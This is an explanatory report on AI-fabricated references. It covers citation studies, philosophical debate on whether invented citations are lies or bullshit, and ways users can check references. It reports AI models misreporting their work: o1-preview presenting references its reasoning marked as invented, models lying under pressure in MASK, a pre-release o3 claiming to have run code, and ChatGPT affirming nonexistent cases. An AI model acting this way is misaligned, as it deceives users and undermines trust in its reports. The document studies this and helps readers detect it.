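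Turning on search also doesn't guarantee fewer invalid references. When Xu and colleagues turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together, the average rate of invalid references barely changed, from 52.7% to 54.8%, while GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This is weak evidence about search itself, because they changed both settings at once. They also controlled both through another company's service, so the results may not reflect the developers' own search products.

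*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tests the later steps better, because it used each developer's own search tool and recorded when the models searched. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 real papers, naming only the first author when a paper had three or more, and asked for complete entries in BibTeX, a common file format for references. The models searched in 97.4% of cases.

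Of the individual details, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from a different source. Only about half of the entries were correct in every detail, and most of the remaining problems were incomplete or corrupted references. The study can't show how often search prevents fabricated references, because the models already had the title of a real paper and didn't need to generate one.

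Search also didn't remove the advantage of well-known papers:

| Papers | Details correct | Page numbers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Little cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 74.9% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 41.4% |

The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so the problem wasn't a failure to search. They may not have found a page with the details, or may have found one and used it badly. The researchers couldn't always tell which, because the developers' search tools don't show whether a model copied a detail or recalled it.

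Consulting more sources didn't ensure more accurate entries. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and Gemini 8, but on recent papers Gemini got 83.4% of the details right and GPT-5 got 56.9%. Claude consulted a median of 10 and got 54.7% right. The quality of the search results, or how the model uses them, probably matters more than their number.

### Copying the record instead of writing it

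A program that fetches the details from a publisher's record can reduce these errors. The BibTeX researchers built one and tried using it in two ways. In the first, GPT-5 and Claude could call the program while searching and writing the entry. In the second, all three models wrote an entry using ordinary search, then received the fetched record and revised their entry to match it.

The separate revision worked better. It raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3% and spoiled only 0.8% of the details that had been right. When the models had to search, fetch and write in one step, they spoiled 4.8% of them.

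The test probably overstates what a user would gain. For the separate revision, the program looked up each paper by its known web address or DOI, but a user asking for a reference may have neither. The researchers also built much of their answer key with the same program, so a mistake in its records could count as a correct answer. The result is still good evidence that models do better when they copy from a reliable record than when they assemble a reference from search results.

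### Invented links in deep research

Deep-research products run many searches and combine the results into a long report with links to sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested two of these products, from Google and OpenAI, in the study of web addresses described earlier. Across the two products, 10.7% of links had apparently never existed, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search.

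The rate of false links was 13.3% for Google's deep research product, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 3.5% for OpenAI's, which is lower than the average for ordinary search. Google's product also had much more influence on the combined figure, because it gave about 113 links per question and OpenAI's gave about 41. The combined figure therefore doesn't show that deep research generally produces more false links.

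About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep-research product had once worked, so it may have found them through an outdated search index. The archive had no record of any of the dead links from four OpenAI models with ordinary search. Those models may have written the addresses from memory or pieced them together from familiar parts, even though search was available.

Checking the links before the user sees them removed nearly all the dead ones. The researchers gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works and let them correct their answers. The share of links that the tool classed as dead or invented fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool's result was unclear for about 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a website blocked automated visits. Most of these were live in a follow-up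 check.

A checking tool helps only if the model acts on the result. In preliminary tests, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The company IntuitionLabs describes an audit of deep-research products in which more than 94% of the links were valid and more than 80% of the sources were relevant, but the products were only 39% to 77% accurate about what the sources said. This is a second-hand summary, so the exact figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, a program that only tests links would miss most of the faulty citations.

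Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested for such errors directly in *HalluHard*. They wrote or collected 950 difficult questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and used another model to generate follow-up questions. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. For programming, a separate procedure looked for invented packages and functions. For the other subjects, a program split the answers into single claims and checked whether each cited source existed with the details given and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

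In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The reference was correct, but according to the paper, the test's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2's rate with reasoning and search was also about 30%. The researchers found that unsupported content remained common even when the models used search. The rates are high partly because many questions were deliberately about obscure material. Half of the research questions, for instance, came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Errors also became more common later in a conversation, as models built on what they had already written.

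Fan and colleagues tested general-purpose models on legal questions taken mostly from Magesh and others, who had earlier studied research tools made for lawyers. Because the models were general-purpose, the results show that legal citation remains difficult with search, but not how often a current specialist product fails.

Unsupported citations are also harder to measure than fabricated ones. The checking program agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether a reference was correct, but only 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The comparison covered just over 120 claims from ten answers. It took the annotators, both postgraduate students, about ten hours, because they had to understand the papers before judging what the models said about them.

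## Is a fabricated reference a lie?

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. In the traditional philosophical definition, to lie is to tell someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. A student who knows that Adam Kalai finished his dissertation in 2001 is lying if he tells a classmate it was 2002, hoping to spoil her bibliography. If he says 2002 because he misremembers the year, he is making an honest mistake. Some philosophers don't require an intention to deceive, because people sometimes tell lies they don't expect anyone to believe, but they still require that the speaker believe the statement is false.

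Now suppose the student has no idea when Kalai finished, and says 2002 because the bibliography needs a year. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of speech bullshit in a 1986 essay that made the word a technical term. Fisher (2024) summarises Frankfurt's account in four conditions. The bullshitter doesn't care whether what she says is true, doesn't care what her audience believes about it, and intends to hide that she is bullshitting. The fourth condition is that bullshitting is incompatible with lying. Fisher's example is a visiting politician who says that a town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

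Bullshit can be true, since the student might have guessed the right answer, 2001. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", or what he is up to. The student pretends to be reporting a fact when he is filling a gap. Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a liar has to pay attention to what is true.

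### The argument that ChatGPT produces bullshit

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in roughly Frankfurt's sense. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it hard bullshit if it is intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit otherwise.

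Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, and so produces soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they should match what its developers designed it to do, which Hicks and colleagues say is to produce convincing, human-like text. One objection is that a rock is also indifferent to the truth, but nobody would call it a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions.

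The argument for hard bullshit needs the stronger assumption that ChatGPT has goals. Training shaped ChatGPT much as natural selection shapes an animal, and some philosophers think such a process can give a system goals. If so, ChatGPT's goal is to seem like a normal conversation partner with beliefs and aims of its own. Hicks and colleagues consider this an attempt to mislead people about what ChatGPT is doing, but they acknowledge that their argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

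They also have practical reasons for replacing the word "hallucination". It suggests that a model misperceives something, so people might expect better inputs to fix the problem. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a version for general readers in Scientific American, they call the term misleading and potentially damaging.

The second possibility is the weak point. It is fair to say that pretraining rewards human-like text, but post-training also rewards correct answers, for example in mathematics. Kalai and colleagues showed that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, but a guess is rewarded only when it is correct. A system trained this way may still bluff, but "indifferent to the truth" doesn't describe its training very well.

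### Three definitions, three verdicts

Fisher accepts the comparison with human bullshitters but thinks Frankfurt's definition doesn't apply so easily to machines. Indifference to the truth may be a state of mind, which a mindless machine couldn't have. Even if indifference only means lacking an attitude, a bullshitter has to say something, and saying something normally requires intentions, which is why wind making a "shhh" sound in the trees isn't telling anyone to be quiet.

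She therefore proposes a definition of "mindless bullshitting" that mentions no mental states: a system does it when it answers a request for facts with a claim it hasn't assessed for truth. A model that writes references from memory usually meets this definition. A model that checks its answer against outside sources doesn't, even if the sources are poor and the answer is false. Fisher points out that people who voice beliefs they formed on poor evidence aren't bullshitting either.

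In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992, a misstep, and photographers capturing the scene. A month later, it answered the same question by saying there was no record of the incident. Fisher first thought ChatGPT had started checking its answers, but other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts, so a better answer is weak evidence that a system has checked anything.

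The definition also leaves open what counts as an assessment. Claude 3.5 Haiku's default "can't answer" circuit responds to whether a name is familiar. Familiarity is relevant to whether an answer will be true, but the circuit doesn't test the answer itself. When a search-based model copies a title from a web page and adds the page numbers from memory, only part of the reference comes from a source.

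David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan proposed in 2025 that philosophers should judge the output rather than the process that produced it. Wyatt's *Output first* summarises their three objections to Hicks and colleagues. The first is that models trained for correctness seem to track the truth to some extent, so they aren't wholly indifferent to it. The second is that comparing a model to a human bullshitter treats it too much like a person, since the human could have cared about the truth. The third is that Hicks and colleagues' account implies that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit, including its useful answers.

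Wyatt builds on this to define bullshit as a claim that is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. He contrasts a list of five nonexistent articles on theories of truth with a critique that finds real flaws in a draft paper's arguments. By his definition, only the list is bullshit, regardless of what happened inside the models that wrote the two texts.

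The definitions give different answers about references:

| Reference | Hicks and colleagues | Fisher | Wyatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, written from memory without a check | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Real paper with the wrong page numbers, written the same way | Bullshit | Bullshit | Not bullshit if it leads the reader to the paper |
| Invented, written the same way | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |
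| Correct, copied from a publisher's record | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Invented by someone else, copied from a web page | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Bullshit |

Wyatt's definition of bullshit matches what a reader cares about, but it doesn't distinguish a careless guess from an honest mistake or a lie, because all three can be equally useless. He also defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not, which has an odd result. In the test by Xu and colleagues, most of Grok 4 Fast's references matched no real title, while most of DeepSeek-V3.1's matched one. If the unmatched references were useless to a reader, then by this definition Grok was bullshitting and DeepSeek wasn't, although both were writing references from memory.

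In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that Fisher, Gunkel and Coghlan didn't fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms. He considers the original argument incoherent in its broader aims, and proposes using philosophical accounts of the functions of artefacts to analyse what language models do. He also presents evidence that calling their output bullshit is counterproductive in education, where it undermines efforts to reduce harm. That would be a reason to avoid the word in teaching, but it wouldn't show that the word is inaccurate.

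### Other ways to describe the error

"Confabulation" has the advantage of not implying an intention to deceive. Hicks and colleagues object that the word suggests something exceptional happens when the model is wrong, and they are right that the same next-token process produces both true and false statements. But the studies of internal activity described earlier found signals that separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, so what happens inside the network isn't always the same in both cases. The comparison with a gap in memory may therefore be better than they allow.

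Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They treat each as a metaphor that uses something familiar about human minds to explain something unfamiliar about chatbots. Such a metaphor can fail because the two things aren't similar enough, because their parts can't be matched in a workable way, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear. Pantsar and Fabry ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors for these mistakes. We might lose very little when describing an invented page number. Mental terms are harder to give up when a model says one thing under pressure and the opposite when asked neutrally, because we need to explain the contrast between the two answers.

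In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds instead describe a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. Such a character would know the literature, so when a user asks for a paper, the model produces the kind of reference the character would give.

Their best-known illustration is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can play without choosing an object, because its answers only have to fit the earlier ones. If the user ends the game and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time.

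Regenerating answers can also help separate kinds of error. A model trained before the 2022 World Cup may keep naming France as the reigning champions, because that was true when its training data ended. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to saying something false in good faith. An invented answer is more likely to change between attempts, as DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday did. Even if the model was playing a character, an invented case causes the same problem for a user who relies on it.

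The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance means attributing beliefs and goals to a system because doing so helps predict its behaviour. This avoids the question of what is really inside the system. A chess player can reasonably say that a program "wants" to protect its queen without having a theory of machine desire.

Hicks and colleagues use the stance to support their view, saying that we predict ChatGPT better by assuming it aims to seem like a person than by assuming it aims to tell the truth. A model that aimed only to sound convincing should name a sport when asked about the unknown Michael Batkin, but Claude 3.5 Haiku declined. The same aim does predict the three false dissertation titles. No single aim of this kind fits all the behaviour, so the stance has to be applied to particular models and situations.

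A more radical view is that language models have no beliefs for their statements to contradict. Hicks and colleagues cite *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, as giving strong reasons to doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs it intends to share. The paper supports them less than this suggests. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways, for instance to sentences containing "not". But they also argued that the standard arguments against models having beliefs are misguided, and that whether models have them is largely an empirical question.

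### Does predicting the next token rule out intent?

"Predicting the next token" describes what pretraining rewards and how a language model outputs text, but not what the network computes to choose each token. The description is therefore not enough to show that a model can't intend anything, though people often argue that it is.

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that tracking what is true could help a network predict text, since much of what people write depends on the facts. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave descendants, and it produced brains that represent where food and predators are. The way selection works doesn't rule out that a fox is stalking a rabbit.

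The rhyme-planning experiment described earlier shows that a model can represent a word well before writing it and shape the line to reach it. This refutes the general claim that models can't plan because they predict one token at a time, but it doesn't show that they plan to deceive. We therefore can't tell whether a given falsehood resembles a lie just from how models are trained and write text, and each kind of case needs its own evidence.

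A useful test is whether the model represents the claim as false and, if so, whether that representation helps produce what it says, for example by leading it to hide something. Fisher imagines a simple system that would meet both conditions because it checks its draft answers and releases only those it judges false. She says this would be akin to human lying rather than bullshitting. The test doesn't require consciousness, so a model could pass it without lying in the full human sense.

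### A guess about an unfamiliar work

When a model invents a paper on an obscure topic, the simplest explanation is that it has no true answer to conceal. GPT-4.1 could have assembled its made-up article on customer data from plausible parts without internally representing that the article didn't exist.

A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 doesn't necessarily represent the date it writes as almost certainly false, because the probability of writing a token isn't a judgement about the finished statement. "Einstein" may have a low probability at the start of a sentence because many other words would also fit, even if nothing about Einstein is in doubt. To show that a model represented its answer as false, researchers would need separate evidence, such as an internal signal tied to that claim or a consistent denial of it in other contexts.

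If a model denies its own claim in another context, that doesn't always show the claim was a lie. GPT-4 rejected its false factors of 9791 in a new session, so it could work out that they were wrong, but this doesn't show that it had done so when it wrote them. People similarly blurt out wrong sums that they would reject on a second look.

### An answer despite a sign of not knowing

An internal signal that a name is unfamiliar comes closer to what the test requires, but it still doesn't represent the answer as false. A student who knows he doesn't know the year is bluffing when he writes one down. He would be lying about the year only if he believed his answer was wrong, though he does mislead his examiner about how he got it.

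The small Gemma 2 model fits this description best. Its network separated known entities from unknown ones much better than its yes-or-no answers did, so it had information about its own ignorance that its answers didn't reflect. Claude's false answer about Andrej Karpathy fits less well. Features for a known answer were active when Claude gave it, so the mistake resembles a false feeling of familiarity more than a bluff.

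Reasoning models can provide stronger evidence, because researchers can read their working. OpenAI's system card for its first reasoning model, o1 (2024), describes a test in which another language model examined the reasoning of an early version, o1-preview, on about 100,000 synthetic prompts. The examining model flagged 0.79% of the responses as deceptive. In 0.38% of all responses, about 380, the reasoning contained some evidence that o1-preview was aware its answer was incorrect. OpenAI called these intentional hallucinations. They occurred mainly when a user asked for references to articles, websites or books that o1-preview couldn't easily verify without searching the web, and it made up plausible ones.

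The claim that the model had no intent to deceive is much weaker for these references than for an ordinary guess, because the reasoning included a sign that the source was wrong or invented, but the answer still presented it as real. The evidence has gaps, since a language model decided which responses to flag, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer. The 0.38% is a share of all the prompts, most of which presumably didn't ask for references, so the rate among requests for references could be much higher. The model tested, o1-preview, is also several generations old.

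### Statements that contradict the model's own reports

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from being wrong. It has more than 1,000 scenarios, each built around a claim. A prompt first pressures the model to say something false. The researchers then ask about the same claim in several neutral ways, without that pressure. If the neutral answers are consistent and the statement under pressure contradicts them, the statement counts as a lie. The researchers then compare the neutral answers with the facts to score accuracy separately.

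In one scenario, the model acts as a public relations assistant for the Fyre Festival, a 2017 event whose organiser went to prison for fraud. GPT-4o denies that the festival cheated its customers when a journalist asks, but says that it did when asked neutrally.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Many of the leading models lied in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and none was openly honest in more than 46%. The remaining responses included evasions, which counted as neither lies nor honest answers. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so greater accuracy doesn't by itself stop a model from stating what it otherwise reports to be false.

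These rates don't apply to ordinary questions, because the researchers designed the scenarios to make models lie. Many scenarios also assign the model a role, such as a spokesperson, so Shanahan and colleagues' account fits them well. A defender of the models could say GPT-4o was playing a dishonest publicist, as an actor might. The comparison is weaker if the journalist is supposed to take the answer as a real statement, since a theater audience knows it is watching a play.

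MASK's method would also exclude most invented references. If a model names a different paper each time it is asked, it gives no consistent report that its answer could contradict. MASK therefore measures something different from how often a model makes things up.

Transluce, a non-profit research group, found a less artificial case in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-release o3 Model* (2025). It tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tools for running code but often claimed to have run it anyway. When one user asked for a large random prime number, o3 said it had generated and tested one with a program. After the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In other conversations, it claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat. Transluce studied these claims in conversations written by people and in many more produced by an automated investigator.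 It found them more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other models.

A claim to have run code looks more like a lie than a false page number does, because it concerns something the speaker did moments ago. But o3 may not have had access to what it had done. OpenAI's system discarded the model's written reasoning after each reply, so that reasoning was no longer in its input when a user asked how it had found the number. Transluce suggests that this could lead the model to invent a plausible account, which would be a confabulation. However, the available tools were fixed throughout, so the lost reasoning can't fully explain why o3 first claimed to have run code. Training that rewards only the final result could also teach a model to describe work it hasn't done.

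When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that 2.1% of the model's responses when reasoning were deceptive in a large set of conversations representative of real use, compared with 4.8% of o3's. In a test in which OpenAI removed the images that questions referred to, GPT-5 still gave confident answers about the missing images 9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for o3. These are a developer's measurements of its own products, but they suggest that training can change such behaviour a lot.

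*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures indifference directly. Its Bullshit Index compares the probability that a model gives to a claim being true, $p$, with whether it makes the claim, $y$, which is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between a model's claims and its estimates of what is likely to be true. If the model claims only what it considers likely, $r$ is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. The index is also close to 0 if the model consistently claims the opposite, because the formula ignores the sign of $r$. A liar's statements, like an honest person's, depend on what is true. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the model's estimates, which is how Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lies.

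Liang and colleagues applied this to small open models acting as shopping assistants, before and after training on human feedback. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in about 21% of answers before the training and about 85% after. The index also rose, although the models' estimates, which the researchers elicited separately, had not departed from the facts to the same extent. The training seems to have changed what the models said more than what they represented as true.

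This is good evidence that rewarding customer satisfaction can produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, and it supports part of what Hicks and colleagues argued. It also shows that a model's indifference to the truth varies with its training. If language models were equally indifferent in everything they wrote, the index would not have varied.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave, and both treat deception separately from overconfidence. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the model to mislead the user by intentionally saying something untrue or deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A user can override this rule, for example by setting up a game, but a company that builds a product on the model can't.

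The Model Spec ranks outcomes under uncertainty from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An invented reference given without warning is a confident wrong answer, so it ranks last whether or not anything in the model represented it as false.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This includes white lies and false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing. The rule applies only to sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay or playing a part at a user's request doesn't break it. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute prohibition, though it isn't on the document's list of them.

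The constitution also asks Claude to be calibrated, which includes acknowledging when it doesn't know something and expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. This covers bluffs that a rule against lying might not cover. If a model has an internal sign that it doesn't know a paper and still gives a full reference without a caveat, it breaks the rule on calibration, whether or not philosophers agree that it deceived anyone.

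These documents show what the companies want, and MASK and Transluce's findings show how far a model's behaviour can be from those aims. The documents also describe models in terms of intentions and beliefs more freely than many philosophers would. A developer can do this for practical reasons, much as Dennett recommends, without claiming to know what a model experiences.

A lack of knowledge and a habit of guessing explain most invented references to unfamiliar works without assuming a hidden true answer, so the view that they involve no intent to deceive is well supported. That view also better describes GPT-4's false factors and Claude's mistake about Karpathy. It is contested when a model's own reasoning indicates that a source is made up, or when a model, under pressure, contradicts what it consistently reports elsewhere. In those cases the behaviour has the structure of a lie, and the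 remaining dispute is whether a language model's reports and representations amount to beliefs.

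## How should users treat these errors, and who answers for them?

Someone who suspects a lie usually looks for a motive, watches how the speaker behaves and, after catching one lie, doubts everything else. These habits work badly on most invented references, because no one is trying to deceive the reader. A chatbot gains nothing by giving a paper the wrong page numbers, and it writes a false title as fluently as a true one, so its tone doesn't reveal the error.

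The request is a better guide to the risk of error than the tone of the reply. The risk is higher when the subject is obscure or recent, when the user wants exact details, when the model writes from memory, and when its instructions leave no room to decline. A user can often tell whether these conditions hold before reading the answer. If a company has set up the chatbot to sell something, the company's motives also matter.

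### One bad reference among ten

Suppose a model gives ten references, each with an 11.4% chance of being bad. That is the lowest no-match rate in Naser's audit, and a rough one, since the strict rule behind it also rejected real papers. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is bad is

$$1-(1-0.114)^{10}\approx 0.70$$

A list contains about one bad reference on average, and about 70% of lists contain at least one. Even if only 1% of references were bad, about one list in ten would still contain one.

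Errors probably aren't independent, because models do worse on some subjects than on others. Suppose half of all lists are on familiar subjects, with an error rate of 2%, and half are on obscure ones, with a rate of 20.8%. The average is still 11.4%, but only about 54% of lists contain a bad reference, because most of the bad references are in the lists on obscure subjects.

In the example, a bad reference comes from an obscure list 91% of the time, so finding one raises the chance that any other reference in the same list is bad from 11.4% to about 19%. The user then has good reason to check the rest, though most of them will still be real. A witness who lied about one point may have lied about others for the same reason. A bad reference shows that the conditions for guessing were present, but the model may still have recalled the next reference correctly.

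Finding a good reference is much less informative. It lowers the risk for each of the others only from 11.4% to about 10.4%. Spot checks can also easily miss an error. If exactly one reference in a list of ten is bad, someone who checks three at random has a 30% chance of finding it.

### Asking the model about its own answer

Asking a model whether a reference is real is not a reliable check, because the model can wrongly confirm a reference it invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, ChatGPT had supplied a lawyer with court decisions that didn't exist. The lawyer asked whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, and ChatGPT answered that it was. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT replied that the case was in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. It gave the same assurance about the others. The judge fined the lawyer, a colleague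 and their firm $5,000.

A model that lacks the knowledge to write a correct reference may also be unable to recognise a false one. If a user asks whether a case the model cited is real, it is likely to answer "yes", because the conversation already presents the case as real. GPT-4 could check its false factors by redoing the arithmetic, but a model cannot calculate whether a court decided a case.

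ChatGPT's answers in *Mata* are old, but the thirteen later models that Xu and colleagues tested did no better than chance at telling valid references from invalid ones. Even a model that did somewhat better would provide weak evidence. Suppose a model labels about 95% of real references and 80% of bad ones "real" (these figures are invented). If 11.4% of references are bad, a "real" label lowers the chance that a reference is bad only to 9.8%, and the opposite label raises it to about 34%. Asking a model might therefore help a user decide which references to check first, but it can't replace checking them.

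Asking "Why did you do that?" has a different weakness, which is that the model's explanation may not match its computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at around 92, while another determined that the last digit was 5. Together, they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

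Claude's explanation resembled what people write about addition, but not what its own network had done. This shows that a model can give a plausible explanation without access to the process it describes, though one small model and one kind of task can't show that every self-explanation is wrong. If a chatbot apologises for a false reference and says that it confused two papers, it may be right, or it may have written the kind of explanation that usually follows such an accusation. The apology is also no evidence that the next reference will be better.

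Passing the text to another AI program may not help either. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes a lawyer who said he had put a brief through three rounds of AI review. Fourteen of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist, and he admitted that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself.

### Three checks on one reference

The same lawyer later filed another document with a false citation, which is a useful example of how to check one. He wrote that his opponents relied on *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC* for a claim under section 349 of New York's General Business Law. He cited a 2018 appeal ruling at 908 F.3d 49 and the 2012 decision it upheld at 44 F. Supp. 3d 1, both from federal courts in Washington, D.C.

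Users can check a citation by looking for the work it names. The Himmelstein citation refers to two decisions, and neither exists. Page 49 of volume 908 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, is in the middle of *United States v. Camara*, a criminal appeal in a different court. The second reference, which should be to the lower court's decision, leads to a 2014 case brought by dog clubs about the legal definition of a pet shop. For an academic paper, the equivalent check is to open the DOI and search separately for the exact title.

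**Match the details.** Searching by name can find something similar. The lawyer gave the court a screenshot of a Google Scholar search that included *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC*, and argued that his citation therefore existed. The case was real, but its details didn't match:

| | As cited | Found by name | The case he meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Comcast of the D.C., LLC | Comcast of the Dist., LLC | Matthew Bender & Co. |
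| Volume and page | 44 F. Supp. 3d 1 | 931 F. Supp. 2d 48 | 37 N.Y.3d 169 |
| Year | 2012 | 2013 | 2021 |
| Discusses section 349? | No such case | No | Yes |

Some citation errors can be found only by reading the cited passage. The 2013 case is about credit reporting and never mentions section 349. If the lawyer had corrected only the volume, page and year to match it, he would have replaced a fabricated reference with a real case that did not support his point. The decision he meant to cite came from New York's highest court, and he had cited it correctly in an earlier filing.

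Doing the checks in this order saves time, because a work that doesn't exist has no details to compare, and reading usually takes longest. Someone with little time could find and match every reference, then read only the passages the argument depends on. A lawyer can't read so selectively, because the court expects him to have read every case he cites.

A search result doesn't always prove that a work exists. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of these entries that matched no real publication. A working DOI isn't conclusive either. ProKazan's *ИИ создал 1655 фальшивых учёных в научном репозитории Zenodo* reports that researchers found more than 1,655 AI-generated records with real DOIs and invented authors on Zenodo, a repository that anyone can upload to. The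 article is a second-hand account of a preprint, but it is still sensible to open the document itself and check who published it.

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checking program. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but Tay found that all seven referred to real works. Some had missing DOIs, altered titles or the wrong first author.

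The checks also have to come after a model's last edit to the text. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, describes using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He knew about hallucinations and checked all the references, but a journal editor queried one of them, and it turned out that the chatbot had added a paper that didn't exist.

Some tasks don't need a language model. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors said they had given Microsoft Copilot a set of PubMed IDs, numbers that each identify one paper in a medical database, to turn into formatted references. They didn't check the result, and most of the dozen or so references in the published article couldn't be traced. An ordinary reference manager could have used the numbers to fetch the correct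 records.

### Leaving room for "I don't know"

Users can also make invented references less likely by asking in a way that makes abstention acceptable. For example:

"Name up to five papers on this subject that you are confident exist. Fewer or none is fine. Leave out any detail you are unsure of, and tell me which references you looked up."

"Up to five" avoids setting a quota, and "so is none" allows the empty answer that Xu and colleagues prohibited in their prompt. Permission to leave out details may prevent some of the distortions that Niimi saw when models had to fill in every field. If an error would be serious, the user can also state a confidence threshold, such as asking the model to answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Gemma abstained more often at higher thresholds, though it didn't follow them exactly.

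A question shouldn't assume that the source exists. "Which ruling established that airlines must do this?" prompts the model to name a case. "Has any court ruled on this? If you don't know of one, say so" makes it easier for the model to answer "I don't know of one."

This can achieve only so much. Naser's models still invented papers despite instructions to cite only ones they were confident existed, and GPT-4.1 got most of its references wrong even though Niimi let it leave fields blank.

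It may be safer not to ask a chatbot for references at all. It can instead suggest search terms or give the specialist term for a problem, and the user can then search a catalogue. A bad search term may waste a minute, but it won't end up in a bibliography. If the user already has the document, they can ask the model to copy out the sentence that supports a claim, then quickly check whether it's there by searching the document for those exact words.

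### Invented references in published papers

Many authors evidently don't make these checks. Tay reports that 41.5% of the 97 researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* copied reference entries without checking them. Two large audits, which used very different methods, have tried to measure the effect on published research.

Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their program looked for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real works will always fail such a search, so the researchers counted only the increase over the failure rate before chatbots became common. If 1% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.39% had none in August 2025, for example, they would attribute 0.39% to hallucination. Their estimates for August 2025 were:

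| Collection | Main fields | Estimated share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

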